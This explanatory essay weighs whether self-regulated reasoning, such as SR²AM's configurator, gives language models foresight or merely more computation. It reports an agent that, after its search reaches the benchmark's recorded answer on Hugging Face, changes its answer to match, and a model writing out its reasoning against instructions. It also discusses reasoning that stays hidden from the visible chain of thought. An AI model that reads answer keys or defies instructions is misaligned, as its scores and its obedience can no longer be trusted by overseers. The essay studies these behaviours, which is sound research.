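# Do self-managed reasoning loops give language models foresight, or only longer outputs?

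## Long reasoning in language models and who decides its length

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such programs. Since 2024, developers have offered models that write out their reasoning, sometimes for pages, before they answer. The newest of these also decide how much reasoning to do, including whether to plan first, whether to check a result or try again, and when to stop. Proponents say this self-management gives the models foresight and restraint. Foresight here means predicting the consequences of possible actions accurately enough to choose better ones, and restraint means stopping or declining to answer when continuing would not be worth the extra computation. Sceptics reply that the models do better because they write more, which is simply a way of computing more.

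### Tokens and reasoning traces

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. To produce each token, the network processes all the text so far, including its own output, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 runs.

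A single run does a limited amount of computation, which leaves little for multiplying two six-digit numbers if the model must give the product at once. If the model writes the partial products first, later runs can build on them. The text a model writes for itself before its answer is called its reasoning trace or chain of thought. Test-time computation is the computation a model does while answering, rather than during training, and researchers usually count it in tokens or attempts.

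Users could get early language models to write a reasoning trace by asking for one. Developers later trained models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long trace before answering, and these are called reasoning models. In the common form of this training, the developer has the model produce a batch of traces for a problem with a known solution and checks only the final answer of each. An update then makes the tokens of the successful traces more probable and those of the failed ones less probable. On hard problems, the successful traces are often the ones in which the model split up the problem, caught a mistake or dropped a bad approach. These steps take tokens, and a reward based only on the final answer does not penalize length, so traces tend to grow as training goes on.

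Reasoning traces have grown long. OpenAI says its current models use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per answer, and it advises developers who are starting out to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. It charges the same rate for reasoning as for the answer, although its API does not show the raw trace. Smaller models also produce long traces. *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open model from 2025 that current ones far surpass. It averaged 2,857 tokens per problem on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and 10,570 on the harder AIME 2024, an American school competition. Some of this length is wasted, since the same paper describes models that recheck what they have already verified or abandon a correct solution. Because long traces are expensive, someone or something has to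 decide how long they should be.

### Who sets the length

In the simplest arrangement, the user decides how much the model reasons. OpenAI's programming interface has an effort setting that ranges from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts every value. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI recommends for most reasoning work, rejects "none". OpenAI suggests "low" for drafting and customer support, and "xhigh", the second-highest level, for security reviews and long research tasks. Such settings are now common enough that the evaluation software described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Reasoning* has a single effort option, which it translates for the models of several developers. Effort can also affect more than the reasoning trace. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that in Claude Code, a programming tool, effort governs how many files the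 model reads and how much it verifies. In every case, the user picks the level before the model starts writing about the problem.

A router moves the choice to a second program. Microsoft offers one on its Foundry platform, a small trained model that is not itself a language model. It reads each prompt together with the conversation so far, estimates how hard the prompt is, and forwards it to the model in a pool that should handle it best. Easy prompts go to fast, cheap models and difficult ones to the strongest. The pool includes a recent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, according to *model-router*, Microsoft's catalogue entry for the product. The router chooses before any reasoning on the prompt begins and plays no part in producing the trace that follows.

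OpenAI has largely retired the most famous router. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a system that sent each ChatGPT message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. It also describes a plan to merge the two. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company ended automatic switching from "Instant" to "Thinking" for Plus and Pro subscribers on September 14, 2026, and they now choose from a menu. Automatic switching for safety purposes remains.

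An external controller, unlike a router, can react to the reasoning as it unfolds. MetaCtrl, built by Wen and colleagues, pauses a reasoning model at the ends of paragraphs so that a separate, smaller language model can read the trace and choose one of four actions: let the reasoning continue, make it more concise, skip to the necessary steps, or stop and answer. Every action except "continue" adds a short instruction to the trace. Reinforcement learning trains only the controller, not the reasoning model. Correct answers earn a bonus for shorter traces, while all wrong answers receive the same penalty, so the controller gains nothing by cutting a failing attempt short. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Wen and colleagues report that average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose by 4.7 points and traces became 53.3% shorter. With the 32-billion-parameter version, traces shrank by nearly half,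 but average accuracy over four benchmarks barely changed, at 62.1% with the controller and 62.3% without it.

Finally, the model can make the decision itself, as current Claude models do with adaptive thinking. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the model decides on each request whether to reason before answering and how much. It may produce no trace for a simple factual question and a long one for a tricky debugging task, and when working with tools it can reason again after each result. Users can still set an effort level, but Anthropic calls this setting "soft guidance", and even the highest level does not guarantee a trace on every request. The only hard limit is a cap on total output.

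In open reasoning models, whose workings anyone can inspect, "deciding" to stop means generating a particular token that closes the trace. The model selects this token from among all the others according to their probabilities, without a separate faculty for making the decision. External software can also force the model to stop. *Meta-R1* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a second language model grades each problem as easy, medium or hard and allots a number of steps accordingly. When the steps run out, the software sets the probability of a closing sentence to 1, which makes the reasoning model output a statement that it has finished.

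Real products mix these arrangements. OpenAI's models adapt the length of their reasoning to the task within each effort level. In *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, the blogger Willison quotes OpenAI on an earlier product in which one model decided when to reason while a router still chose between models. A self-managed reasoning loop, in the full sense, requires more than an effort setting, which only shifts how readily a model reasons, or a router, which only chooses the model. It is a repeated cycle in which the model itself decides whether to plan, continue, check, retry or stop.

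### Monitoring and control

Psychologists had terms for such loops long before language models had them. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide thinking into two levels. The object level does the work, such as memorising a word, and the meta level keeps a simplified model of that work and supervises it. Monitoring carries information about the work to the meta level. Through control, the meta level changes the work by starting an activity, letting it continue or ending it.

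A student learning vocabulary from cards judges after each card how likely they are to remember the word in the exam (monitoring), then either studies the card again or moves on (control). In Nelson and Narens's account, the student starts with a target level of mastery and keeps returning to a card until they judge that they have reached it.

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Wu and Was (2025) tested a version of this with American college students. The students saw pairs of Swahili and English words, did a sum to clear their heads, and then chose between "Study Again" and "Next". In two experiments with 74 participants each, they later remembered the pairs for which they had chosen "Next" better than the pairs they had wanted to see again, so their choices were informative about what they knew. But people who monitor their learning and act on the result can still stop far too early. Nelson and Narens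 report an experiment in which students were to study each item until they were sure of recalling it. The goal was 100% recall, but the students recalled 49%.

Either flow can also occur without the other. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. A language model fits this description if it writes "I am not sure about this step" and then continues exactly as it would have anyway. Nelson and Narens also describe control without feedback, which is roughly the position of a user who sets the effort to "high" and then doesn't check on the reasoning. For a language model, then, monitoring means estimating how its own reasoning is going, for example how likely the current answer is to be right. Metacognitive control means changing the reasoning because of that estimate, so a change that would have happened anyway doesn't count.

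It is debatable whether this picture fits language models. Dong and colleagues contend that reasoning models lack a meta level and that generating text one token at a time interferes with self-monitoring, so they add a second model. That conclusion seems hasty, because Nelson and Narens define the levels by the direction in which information flows, which doesn't require two separate machines. One network could fill both roles, writing a step of algebra in one sentence and assessing it in the next. Whether it does so has to be tested by experiment, since the trace alone is not enough to tell. Nelson and Narens warned against taking people's reports about their own minds at face value, and treated those reports as data to be explained, including their distortions. A model's remarks about its own reasoning should be treated the same way.

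### One loop and two explanations

Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5 but not by both. In an invented trace, the model plans to count the multiples of 3, add the multiples of 5, and correct for the overlap. It first calculates 33 plus 20, minus the 6 numbers divisible by both, and gets 47. It then checks the method on the numbers from 1 to 15. The method gives 5 plus 3 minus 1, or 7, but only 6 numbers qualify (3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12). The overlap must be subtracted twice because the sum counts each shared number twice. The model recalculates 33 plus 20 minus 12, gets 41, confirms that the corrected method also fits the small case, and stops.

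There are two ways to explain how the loop turned a wrong answer into a right one. The first is that the model's decisions were responsible. Something in its state indicated that 47 was doubtful, so it checked the answer, retried when the check failed, and stopped when the second check passed. If so, the same model would do worse if it spent an equal number of tokens but ignored those signals. The second explanation is that the decisions made no difference. The model wrote more text, the extra text contained another attempt, and a simple rule such as "always work every problem twice" would have corrected the answer just as well.

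A reasoning trace can't show whether a gain came from the model's good decisions about how to reason or only from longer output, because both explanations predict the same text. But they make different predictions about other problems. A model that decides well should leave its correct answers alone, check only the doubtful ones and stop when more work would help little. Theorists describe this stopping rule using the value of computation, which *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) defines as the expected improvement in a decision minus the cost of deliberating. The first explanation would lead developers to train models to judge their own progress, and the second to let them generate more tokens. Both may be partly right, with good decisions producing the gain on some kinds of problem and length on others, so the question throughout is how much each contributes.

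Researchers mostly score models in two ways. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves when it tries each one once. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k tries. If a model has probability p of solving a problem, and its tries are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, a 30% chance on one try becomes about 83% over five tries.

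Pass@1 and Pass@k can differ widely. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half scores 50% on both, however large k is. A model with an even chance of solving every problem on each attempt also has a Pass@1 of 50%, but its Pass@10 is above 99%. Pass@k overstates a model's ability in one respect, because it gives credit for a correct answer among several even if the model couldn't have picked it out.

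A self-managed loop makes Pass@1 harder to distinguish from measures that allow several attempts. The model gives one final answer, so researchers score it by Pass@1, but its trace may contain three or four attempts. Comparing that score with the Pass@1 of a model that answers immediately therefore compares several attempts with one.

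## The argument that self-regulation adds foresight and restraint

Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, make the fullest case that a model's own decisions about its reasoning produce the gain. They trained two language models, both named SR²AM, to decide at every turn of a task whether to write a plan and how far ahead it should reach. The models are agents, which means that they work in turns and can end each turn by calling a tool, such as a web search, a browser or a program that runs Python code. The argument behind them has four premises:

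1. Without any control over planning, reasoning models write longer and longer traces as reinforcement learning goes on, and their accuracy does not keep up.
2. Planning is simulation. The agent proposes actions, predicts the state each would lead to, and picks the sequence that best serves its goal.
3. A model can learn when planning is worth doing and how deep it should go, so it need not plan at every turn.
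4. Reinforcement learning then improves such a model by making it plan further ahead, rather than more often.

A model has foresight if predicted states guide its choices and training extends those predictions, and it has restraint if it also skips planning when planning would not help. This argument is attractive partly because it explains how a written plan could help. An agent that has written down what it expects can notice when events turn out differently, and developers can inspect, shorten or omit a plan that has its own section of the trace.

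### Configurator, planner and actor

An agent rarely sees the full state of the world. A model researching a question online knows only what its searches have returned, so it works from a belief about the situation, written ŝₜ at turn t. A world model is anything that predicts the next belief from the current one and a proposed action. With a good world model, an agent could try out many sequences of actions in simulation, add up the progress it expects from each, and take the best. An exact search of this kind is intractable, so Deng and colleagues have a planner approximate it. The planner's output is a plan:

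c = (ŝₜ, a′ₜ, ŝₜ₊₁, a′ₜ₊₁, …)

It begins with the current belief, then alternates between proposed actions and the beliefs the agent expects to hold after them.

Deng and colleagues then split the probability that the agent takes action a into three factors:

p(a | ŝ) = Σ p_actor(a | ŝ, c) × p_planner(c | ŝ, u) × p_configurator(u | ŝ)

On the right-hand side, the configurator uses the current belief to make a decision u, which is to write a new plan, continue with the old one, or use no plan. The planner produces a plan c given that decision, and the actor chooses the action given the plan, which may be empty. The sum runs over every decision and plan the model might have written. An ordinary reasoning model has a single undivided trace between the belief and the action.

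The rules of probability allow the formula's factorisation for any process that makes a decision, writes a plan and then acts, provided the decision affects the action only through the plan. It would hold equally for a model that planned at random and predicted nonsense. In SR²AM, one network performs all three steps in a single reasoning trace and also serves as the world model. Deng and colleagues announce a proof, to appear in a separate manuscript, that adding a "reasonably accurate" world model to any agent leaves it no worse off, so the argument depends heavily on how accurate the predictions are.

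In one of the printed traces, the larger SR²AM model has to estimate the minimum uncertainty in an electron's energy and choose among four orders of magnitude. It first reasons freely until it has a formula. It then writes a plan with labelled fields for the current state, an action (compute the energy in Python), an expected outcome, a next action (compare the result with the options) and so on up to the final answer. The code returns about 10⁻¹⁶ joules, which is one of the options. On the next turn the model skips planning by writing "Plan: None" and runs a web search to check the method, but the search finds nothing useful. The model then plans a recalculation but leaves out a line of code. It skips planning again while it fixes the error, gets the same order of magnitude as before, and answers.

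### Where the plans came from

Deng and colleagues first trained both models to reproduce example trajectories, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and then applied reinforcement learning, so neither model learned to plan from scratch.

For the smaller model, Deng and colleagues prompted OpenAI's o4-mini to act as a configurator that could call separate modules for planning, reflection, summaries and identifying the user's intent. They kept the 4,845 trajectories that reached a correct answer and contained more than three calls to modules or tools, and used them to train Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025 with 8 billion parameters. The configurator could in principle call modules freely, but they instructed it in the prompt to analyse the user's intent first, then plan, then reflect on the plan. Some of what the small model learned about when to plan therefore came from this prescribed order.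 The same method gave only a modest improvement on a 32-billion-parameter model, so they turned to a second method.

To train the larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, Deng and colleagues added plans to reasoning traces after the problems had been solved. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much bigger open model, first solved the problems in its usual way. The same model then read each complete trajectory, judged for every turn whether a plan was necessary and, if so, wrote one. Deng and colleagues appended the plan to the original reasoning for that turn. The annotation instructions ruled out plans that contradicted the action taken in that turn or included specific results from later turns, but allowed placeholders for those results. For web research, where outcomes are hard to predict, Deng and colleagues limited plans to two steps. This process produced 10,787 training examples.

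The order of events in these examples weakens the claim about foresight. The annotator fitted a plan to each action after the teacher had taken it, so the annotated predictions never changed what the teacher did. The trained model does write its plan before it acts, so the plan could influence the action, but the examples don't show this happening.

Reinforcement learning could have supplied what the examples lacked, but the reward did not depend on whether predictions came true. A trajectory received 1 if its answer was correct and it followed the required format, including the format for plans, and 0.8 if only the answer was correct. A trajectory with a wrong answer received 0.2 if it followed the format, 0.1 if only the final answer was in a readable form, and 0 otherwise.

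### Accuracy and token use

Deng and colleagues tested the finished models on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, science, data tables and web research, and averaged the Pass@1 scores, weighting each benchmark equally. The smaller model averaged 57.0. The table compares the larger model with four others.

| Model | Pass@1 | Reasoning tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| SR²AM, 30 billion parameters | 71.3 | 5,518 |
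| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 with the same tools, before this training | 53.1 | 5,410 |
| MiroThinker-v1.5-30B, an agent trained without explicit planning | 74.2 | 11,295 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with the same tools | 73.2 | 3,012 |
| GPT-5.4 at its highest effort with the same tools | 78.3 | 4,822 |

The first two rows support the proponents. Training raised the score by 18 points while the number of reasoning tokens hardly changed, so longer traces cannot explain the improvement. The model must have learned something that helped, but it could just as easily have been better search habits or more careful use of Python as better planning.

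Deng and colleagues stress the comparison with MiroThinker. SR²AM used 51.2% fewer tokens and scored 2.9 points lower. About half of that deficit comes from one benchmark, BrowseComp, whose questions require long searches. SR²AM scored 22.5 on it and MiroThinker 38.6. The two models also differ in training data and training method, so the comparison does not isolate the configurator's effect. The token count also excludes tool calls and their results, so it omits some of the computation that a long search requires.

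DeepSeek-V3.2 fits the argument even less well. It was the source of the larger model's training traces, it has no configurator, and it scored slightly higher than SR²AM with 45% fewer reasoning tokens. Its network is far larger, so each token costs more to produce and the model isn't necessarily cheaper to run. But reasoning with fewer tokens evidently doesn't require a separate planning stage. All of these models, including GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, have since been overtaken.

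### Growth without matching gains

The evidence for the premise about runaway traces comes mainly from the 8-billion-parameter model. Deng and colleagues trained an ordinary Qwen3-8B for 400 steps with reinforcement learning and no planning format, then compared it with SR²AM. By the end, SR²AM solved 56.2% of problems, compared with 47.6% for the baseline, and used 34.1% fewer reasoning tokens. The baseline had peaked at step 200 and then declined.

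That gap is too wide to be a sampling accident. Only SR²AM kept getting more accurate as training went on, but both models used more tokens, so the growth in tokens was less one-sided than the premise suggests. The baseline started at about 4,100 tokens per trajectory, and the 34.1% increase implies that it finished at around 5,500. SR²AM went from about 2,100 to 3,600, which is as large an increase in tokens and a much larger one in proportion.

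Part of the reason may be that the baseline ran out of context, the text a model can take in at once. Both models had a limit of 40,960 tokens. The share of the baseline's runs that exceeded this limit rose to 22.4%, while almost none of SR²AM's did. If all the overflowing runs counted as failures, the baseline succeeded in 61% of the runs that fit (47.6 out of 77.6 per hundred), which is better than SR²AM's overall rate. This comparison favors the baseline, because the runs that overflowed were probably on hard problems. Still, the gap would disappear if 38% of those runs had succeeded with more space.

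Deng and colleagues could fairly answer that an agent is more useful if it stays within its context limit. But keeping traces short is a different skill from predicting consequences, and a simple length penalty might also teach an agent to keep them short.

The two models also began reinforcement learning at different points, because SR²AM had already been trained on 4,845 successful trajectories by o4-mini and the baseline had not. To address this objection, Deng and colleagues ran a second comparison using o4-mini to generate both sets of training data, one with their multi-module system and one without the modules. They trained Qwen3-8B on 800 to 3,200 examples from one set or the other and tested the results on 300 held-out problems, averaging six runs. Training on the multi-module data produced higher scores at every training-set size, by 1.2 to 3.5 points in Pass@1 and by 1.5 to 3.4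 in Pass@3.

This is the best evidence in the paper that the structure itself helps, and its consistency across sizes strengthens it. However, for the unstructured examples, o4-mini supplied only its actions, and a different model, GPT-4.1, then guessed at the reasoning behind each step. Text that a weaker reasoner invents afterwards may be worse training material than the modules' own output, whatever its format. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to the structured content, but their comparison also changes which model wrote the text. The choice of teacher clearly matters. When they replaced o4-mini with Qwen3-Coder-480B in the structured pipeline, Pass@1 rose from 60.9 to 72.9 as the data doubled from 1,600 to 3,200 examples.

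### What the predicted states add

Deng and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of the training data for the 30-billion-parameter model to see how it performed without them. They tested each version three times on 30 questions from each of the 11 benchmarks. All rows except the last show models before reinforcement learning.

| Training data | Reasoning tokens | Pass@1 | Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
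| Full design | 4,925 | 66.6 | 79.4 |
| No free-form reasoning, only plans | 1,188 | 46.8 | 66.1 |
| Plans as ordinary text, without the sequence of actions and predicted states | 4,602 | 65.2 | 78.5 |
| No option to skip planning | 5,451 | 65.2 | 78.8 |
| No cap on the length of web plans | 4,829 | 65.3 | 77.3 |
| Teacher's original traces, no added plans | 3,844 | 65.3 | 78.5 |
| Full design, then reinforcement learning | 5,414 | 72.8 | 82.4 |

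The full design beats the teacher's plain traces by 1.3 points, but its outputs are 28% longer. A comparison with equal token limits would have given the plain version the extra 1,081 tokens too, for example for second attempts at some questions. On these figures, a sceptic can attribute the entire difference to added computation.

The 1.3-point gap may be due to chance. If all 990 runs were independent, the standard error of the first score would be √(0.666 × 0.334 / 990), or about 1.5 points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores would be about 2.1 points, so a gap of 1.3 points would often occur by chance. Repeated runs on one question are not independent, because some questions are easier than others. At the extreme, if all three runs always agreed, the effective sample size would be 330 and the standard error of each score would rise to 2.6 points.

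A paired test, which compares the two versions question by question, would be more precise because it removes differences in difficulty between questions. The Pass@3 scores put a bound on its precision. Let q be the chance that the full design fails a given question. Across questions, q averages 1 − 0.666, or 0.334, and q³, the chance of failing three times in a row, averages 1 − 0.794, or 0.206. The average of q² is at most the square root of the product of these averages, or 0.262. The run-to-run variance, the average of q − q², is therefore at least 0.072. The plain version gives almost the same figure. With 990 runs on each side, the standard error of the difference is at least √(2 × 0.072 / 990), or 1.2 points, so even with ideal pairing, a gain of 1.3 points is about one standard error. This calculation doesn't account for how scores might vary if the models were trained again on the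 same data.

Deng and colleagues report no confidence intervals or paired tests in the main text or appendices, so their conclusion that "each component contributes distinctly" is too strong for most of the table. The most direct test of foresight removes the predicted states from plans, leaving ordinary text. This lowers the score by 1.4 points and token use by 7%, but these differences could also be noise.

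Among the ablations, only removing free-form reasoning clearly affects accuracy, lowering it by nearly 20 points. This ablation takes away the ordinary, undivided reasoning that proponents of self-regulation consider inadequate for planning, and leaves only plans, which are a poor substitute for it.

Reinforcement learning also raised Pass@1 by 6.2 points while increasing token use by 10%. Deng and colleagues did not run the same reinforcement learning on the model trained with plain teacher traces, so it is unknown whether the gain depended on the plans. That experiment would have tested their claim that the structured version is a better starting point.

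### How much restraint the configurator shows

The strongest evidence for restraint comes from comparing a model that could skip planning with one that had to plan at every turn. The model that could skip planning used 4,925 tokens, nearly 10% fewer than the other model's 5,451, with no sign of lower accuracy. It still used more tokens than the teacher's traces without added plans.

The model doesn't skip planning often, either. It left 15.6% of turns without a plan before reinforcement learning and 13.6% afterwards. One shouldn't expect it to skip more, because its reward, unlike MetaCtrl's, didn't penalize token use. When training the larger model, Deng and colleagues also discarded runs that the length limit cut off, so that model never learned from the failures most typical of excessive reasoning.

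A model can also skip planning but keep searching. In the electron problem, the model had its answer after one calculation, but it wrote "Plan: None" and then ran an unnecessary web search. Restraint here would have meant answering right after the calculation.

A second example that Deng and colleagues discuss is worse for the proponents. The question, from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, asks for the French equivalent of the Gaulish name Odobeccus. The first search brings up the answer, "Sent-du-Bec". Before reinforcement learning, SR²AM accepted it after one more search and was right in all three attempts, as was a version trained on plain traces. After reinforcement learning, SR²AM kept planning to confirm the answer in etymological sources, used more than 60 messages, and gave the phrase without its hyphens, which the grader marked wrong. It failed all three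 attempts. Deng and colleagues conclude that the model learned when not to plan mostly from the supervised examples, and that reinforcement learning has not yet refined this.

Similar trouble appears when developers give agents a world model to consult as a tool. According to *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), such agents tended to hesitate and over-analyse.

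Skipping plans more often would not show that a model has metacognitive control, since it might skip them on the wrong turns. Deng and colleagues compare selective planning with constant planning, but not with planning on the same share of turns chosen at random. If random choice did as well, the saving would come from writing fewer plans rather than from the model's judgement about when to plan.

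### Longer plans and foresight

The last premise rests on how plans changed during reinforcement learning. The average planning horizon grew by 22.8%, while the share of turns with a plan rose by only 2.0 percentage points. Horizons lengthened in all four subject areas, most in science (32.7%) and least in web research (20.9%). The *SR2AM* project page describes this as a configurator that "learns to invoke deeper planning when it helps".

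The percentages make the change sound larger than it is. Plans of two or more steps rose from 5.3% of turns to 14.9%. Subtracting these and the unplanned turns leaves one-step plans on 79.1% of turns before reinforcement learning and 71.5% after, so more than four in five plans still covered only one step. Unless a few plans were extremely long, the average plan started near one step and grew by about a quarter of a step.

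It is also unclear how far ahead a step reaches because, by the paper's definition, one step in a plan may summarise several real turns or cover only part of one. A model that began to split "search and read the best page" into two steps would double its measured horizon without looking any further ahead, and the step count doesn't distinguish this from real progress. The count also doesn't show whether the added steps were on the turns where looking ahead would help, as the project page claims they were.

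More basically, counting steps measures how much the model writes about the future, but foresight also requires that the predictions be accurate and that the model use them to choose. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy was a problem for Youtu-LLM-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on examples with written lookahead, it produced well-formed forecasts that were often unfounded or misleading, which they call the "format-capability gap". To fix this, they added forecasts to the training data much earlier and changed the reward, so that the model was rewarded when events it had predicted occurred and penalized when its stated confidence was wrong. SR²AM's training has no similar reward or penalty.

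Better results alone would not show that a model has foresight. Chen and Chen (2026) report in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* that written simulations raised the success rate of Qwen3.8-27B, a newer open model, from 81.3% to 90.3% in a text-based household game, although about two thirds of the objects the model predicted it would find were not there.

Deng and colleagues illustrate what they call anticipatory planning with a question about how many non-native crocodiles people found in Florida from 2000 through 2020, according to a US government database. Three versions of the model each counted six Nile crocodiles and one Morelet's crocodile, and two answered seven. The third, which had been trained with reinforcement learning, planned one more check for other species. Its search led to a page of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, where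 the recorded answer was six. It changed its answer to six and was marked correct.

Deng and colleagues describe this as validation against an authoritative source. Without the plan, the model would have stopped at seven. But it came across the answer key without having predicted that its count was one too high or where the correct figure would turn up. In another of their examples, a competition problem about rectangles in a twelve-sided figure, the plan included a sensible fallback of counting the rectangles by computer if no solution turned up online. The model found a published solution and didn't need the fallback, so the example shows that it could write a contingency plan, but not whether it would have carried one out.

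Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate the predicted states or the configurator's decisions in isolation. They suggest comparing the states with what the tools returned, and the decisions with what hindsight shows to have been best. The first comparison would test whether the model really predicts, but many of the present plans would be hard to score. In the electron problem, the plan's expected outcome for the first calculation was to "obtain ΔE value", which happens whenever the code runs. A useful test would need plans with predictions that can turn out wrong, such as which page contains a figure or which option a calculation will rule out.

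## What extra computation buys without self-management

Sceptics can explain why longer traces help without assuming that a model predicts anything or decides well about when to plan. Extra tokens give the model more passes through the network, somewhere to keep intermediate results, and room for further attempts at the problem. A fixed rule written without knowledge of the problem could provide all three.

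### Why one pass is not enough

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token in the text, using what the layer below computed for that token and the ones before it. A long prompt gets a lot of computation, but most of it runs in parallel. The number of layers limits how many sequential steps a single pass can carry out, however hard the question is.

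Suppose a performer hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups hundreds of times. Each swap is trivial, but its effect on the ball depends on all the swaps before it. A model that writes down the ball's position after every swap only has to do one easy step at a time, because the position it has just written becomes input to the next pass, which starts again from the bottom layer. If the model must answer immediately, it has to work through all the swaps in a single pass. It could use fewer layers by combining neighbouring swaps first, but theorists believe that any fixed number of layers will be too few for a long enough series.

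Theorists formalize this limit as TC⁰, roughly the class of problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve if its width can grow with the input. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey of such results, places essentially all transformers without a reasoning trace in TC⁰. With a long enough trace, transformers can solve classes of problems that theorists believe are much larger, and with an unlimited trace they can imitate any computer program.

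Experiments fit the theory. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), writing out steps helped only on inherently serial problems, not on those in TC⁰. The same paper cites a 2021 experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, in which a 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6% with written steps and 5.2% after fine-tuning to answer without them.

A model can benefit from serial steps without evaluating its own progress. If it automatically records every swap, it gets the full benefit. But the text has to contain the right intermediate results, so the benefit depends on the text's content as well as its length.

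### Filler tokens

Researchers separate computation from content by replacing the reasoning trace with filler tokens, such as a row of dots that is the same for every question. The network still processes each dot, and at every layer a dot's position can draw on the question and the earlier dots. However, the next dot is fixed in advance, so nothing computed in the top layer returns to the bottom one. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) describes filler as making computation wider, while a written trace makes it deeper. According to a proof in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), transformers with filler can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, provided the filler grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length. Filler could help a model check many combinations at once, but it shouldn't help the model follow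 the cups indefinitely.

Early results were discouraging. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, replacing its reasoning with filler tokens up to the length of its longest trace for each question. Accuracy did not rise on any set and fell slightly on two. Real reasoning text raised the same model's accuracy on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, from 28% to 43%.

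That model might never have learned to use filler, so Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a transformer with 34 million parameters and four layers on a problem that suits parallel computation. The input is a list of short strings of digits, and the model must determine whether any three of them add up to a multiple of ten in every position. With filler, each dot can add a different pair of strings, and the next layer can look for a third string that completes each sum. On lists of twelve strings, the model with filler was right 100% of the time. Models that had to answer immediately reached 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as many passes through the training data.

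On a second task, matching pairs in a disguised list, accuracy was 95.1% with written reasoning, 93.6% with filler and 78.7% with neither. Filler gave about nine tenths of the benefit of written reasoning, but only because Pfau and colleagues had chosen a parallel task and trained the model on worked solutions that split into independent parts. On the three-string problem, models trained on filler alone did no better than models that answered at once. Models trained on ordinary step-by-step solutions, where later steps depend on earlier ones, also failed to learn to use filler in eight of nine runs.

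More recent large models benefit from filler without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt reports that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51% when the model had to answer without reasoning. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one task, two-fact addition, the models answer questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" In another, they are given a list of invented variables, some defined by simple equations, and must work out a value that follows from them. The last row of the table shows Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, with its reasoning switched off.

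| Model | Two-fact addition, no filler | With filler | Equations, no filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 21.1% | 24.1% | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 27.3% | 35.6% | 18.4% | 36.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 39% | 48% | 31% | 46% |

Kimi K2 had slightly easier equations than DeepSeek V3, so the two rows aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek V3 gained little on addition partly because filler also made some right answers wrong. Filler corrected about 9% of the answers, so it must have made around 6% wrong that had been right.

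To see how the computation was laid out, Brauer and colleagues also translated DeepSeek V3's internal states into the tokens they most resembled while the model solved equations. With written reasoning, each intermediate value appeared just before the model wrote it. With filler, the values appeared in the order they normally form from lower to higher layers in a single pass, but spread over the filler dots. One would expect this pattern if filler adds width rather than depth, though they examined it on only one task.

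Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found that the effect varies a lot between models. They gave 13 models arithmetic and four-digit multiplication problems, with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication and nothing on arithmetic, and GLM-5 had no significant gain on either. The largest gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is unreliable because that model often wrote out its reasoning against instructions, and discarding those answers may have left mostly easier problems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

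Some of the gain from filler may not come from computing the answer. Baherwani and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication was 57.3% without filler and 60.9% with it. Accuracy was still 60.7% when they prevented the filler positions from reading anything before them, including the question. In that setting, the model couldn't have used those positions to work on the problem, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributes its attention.

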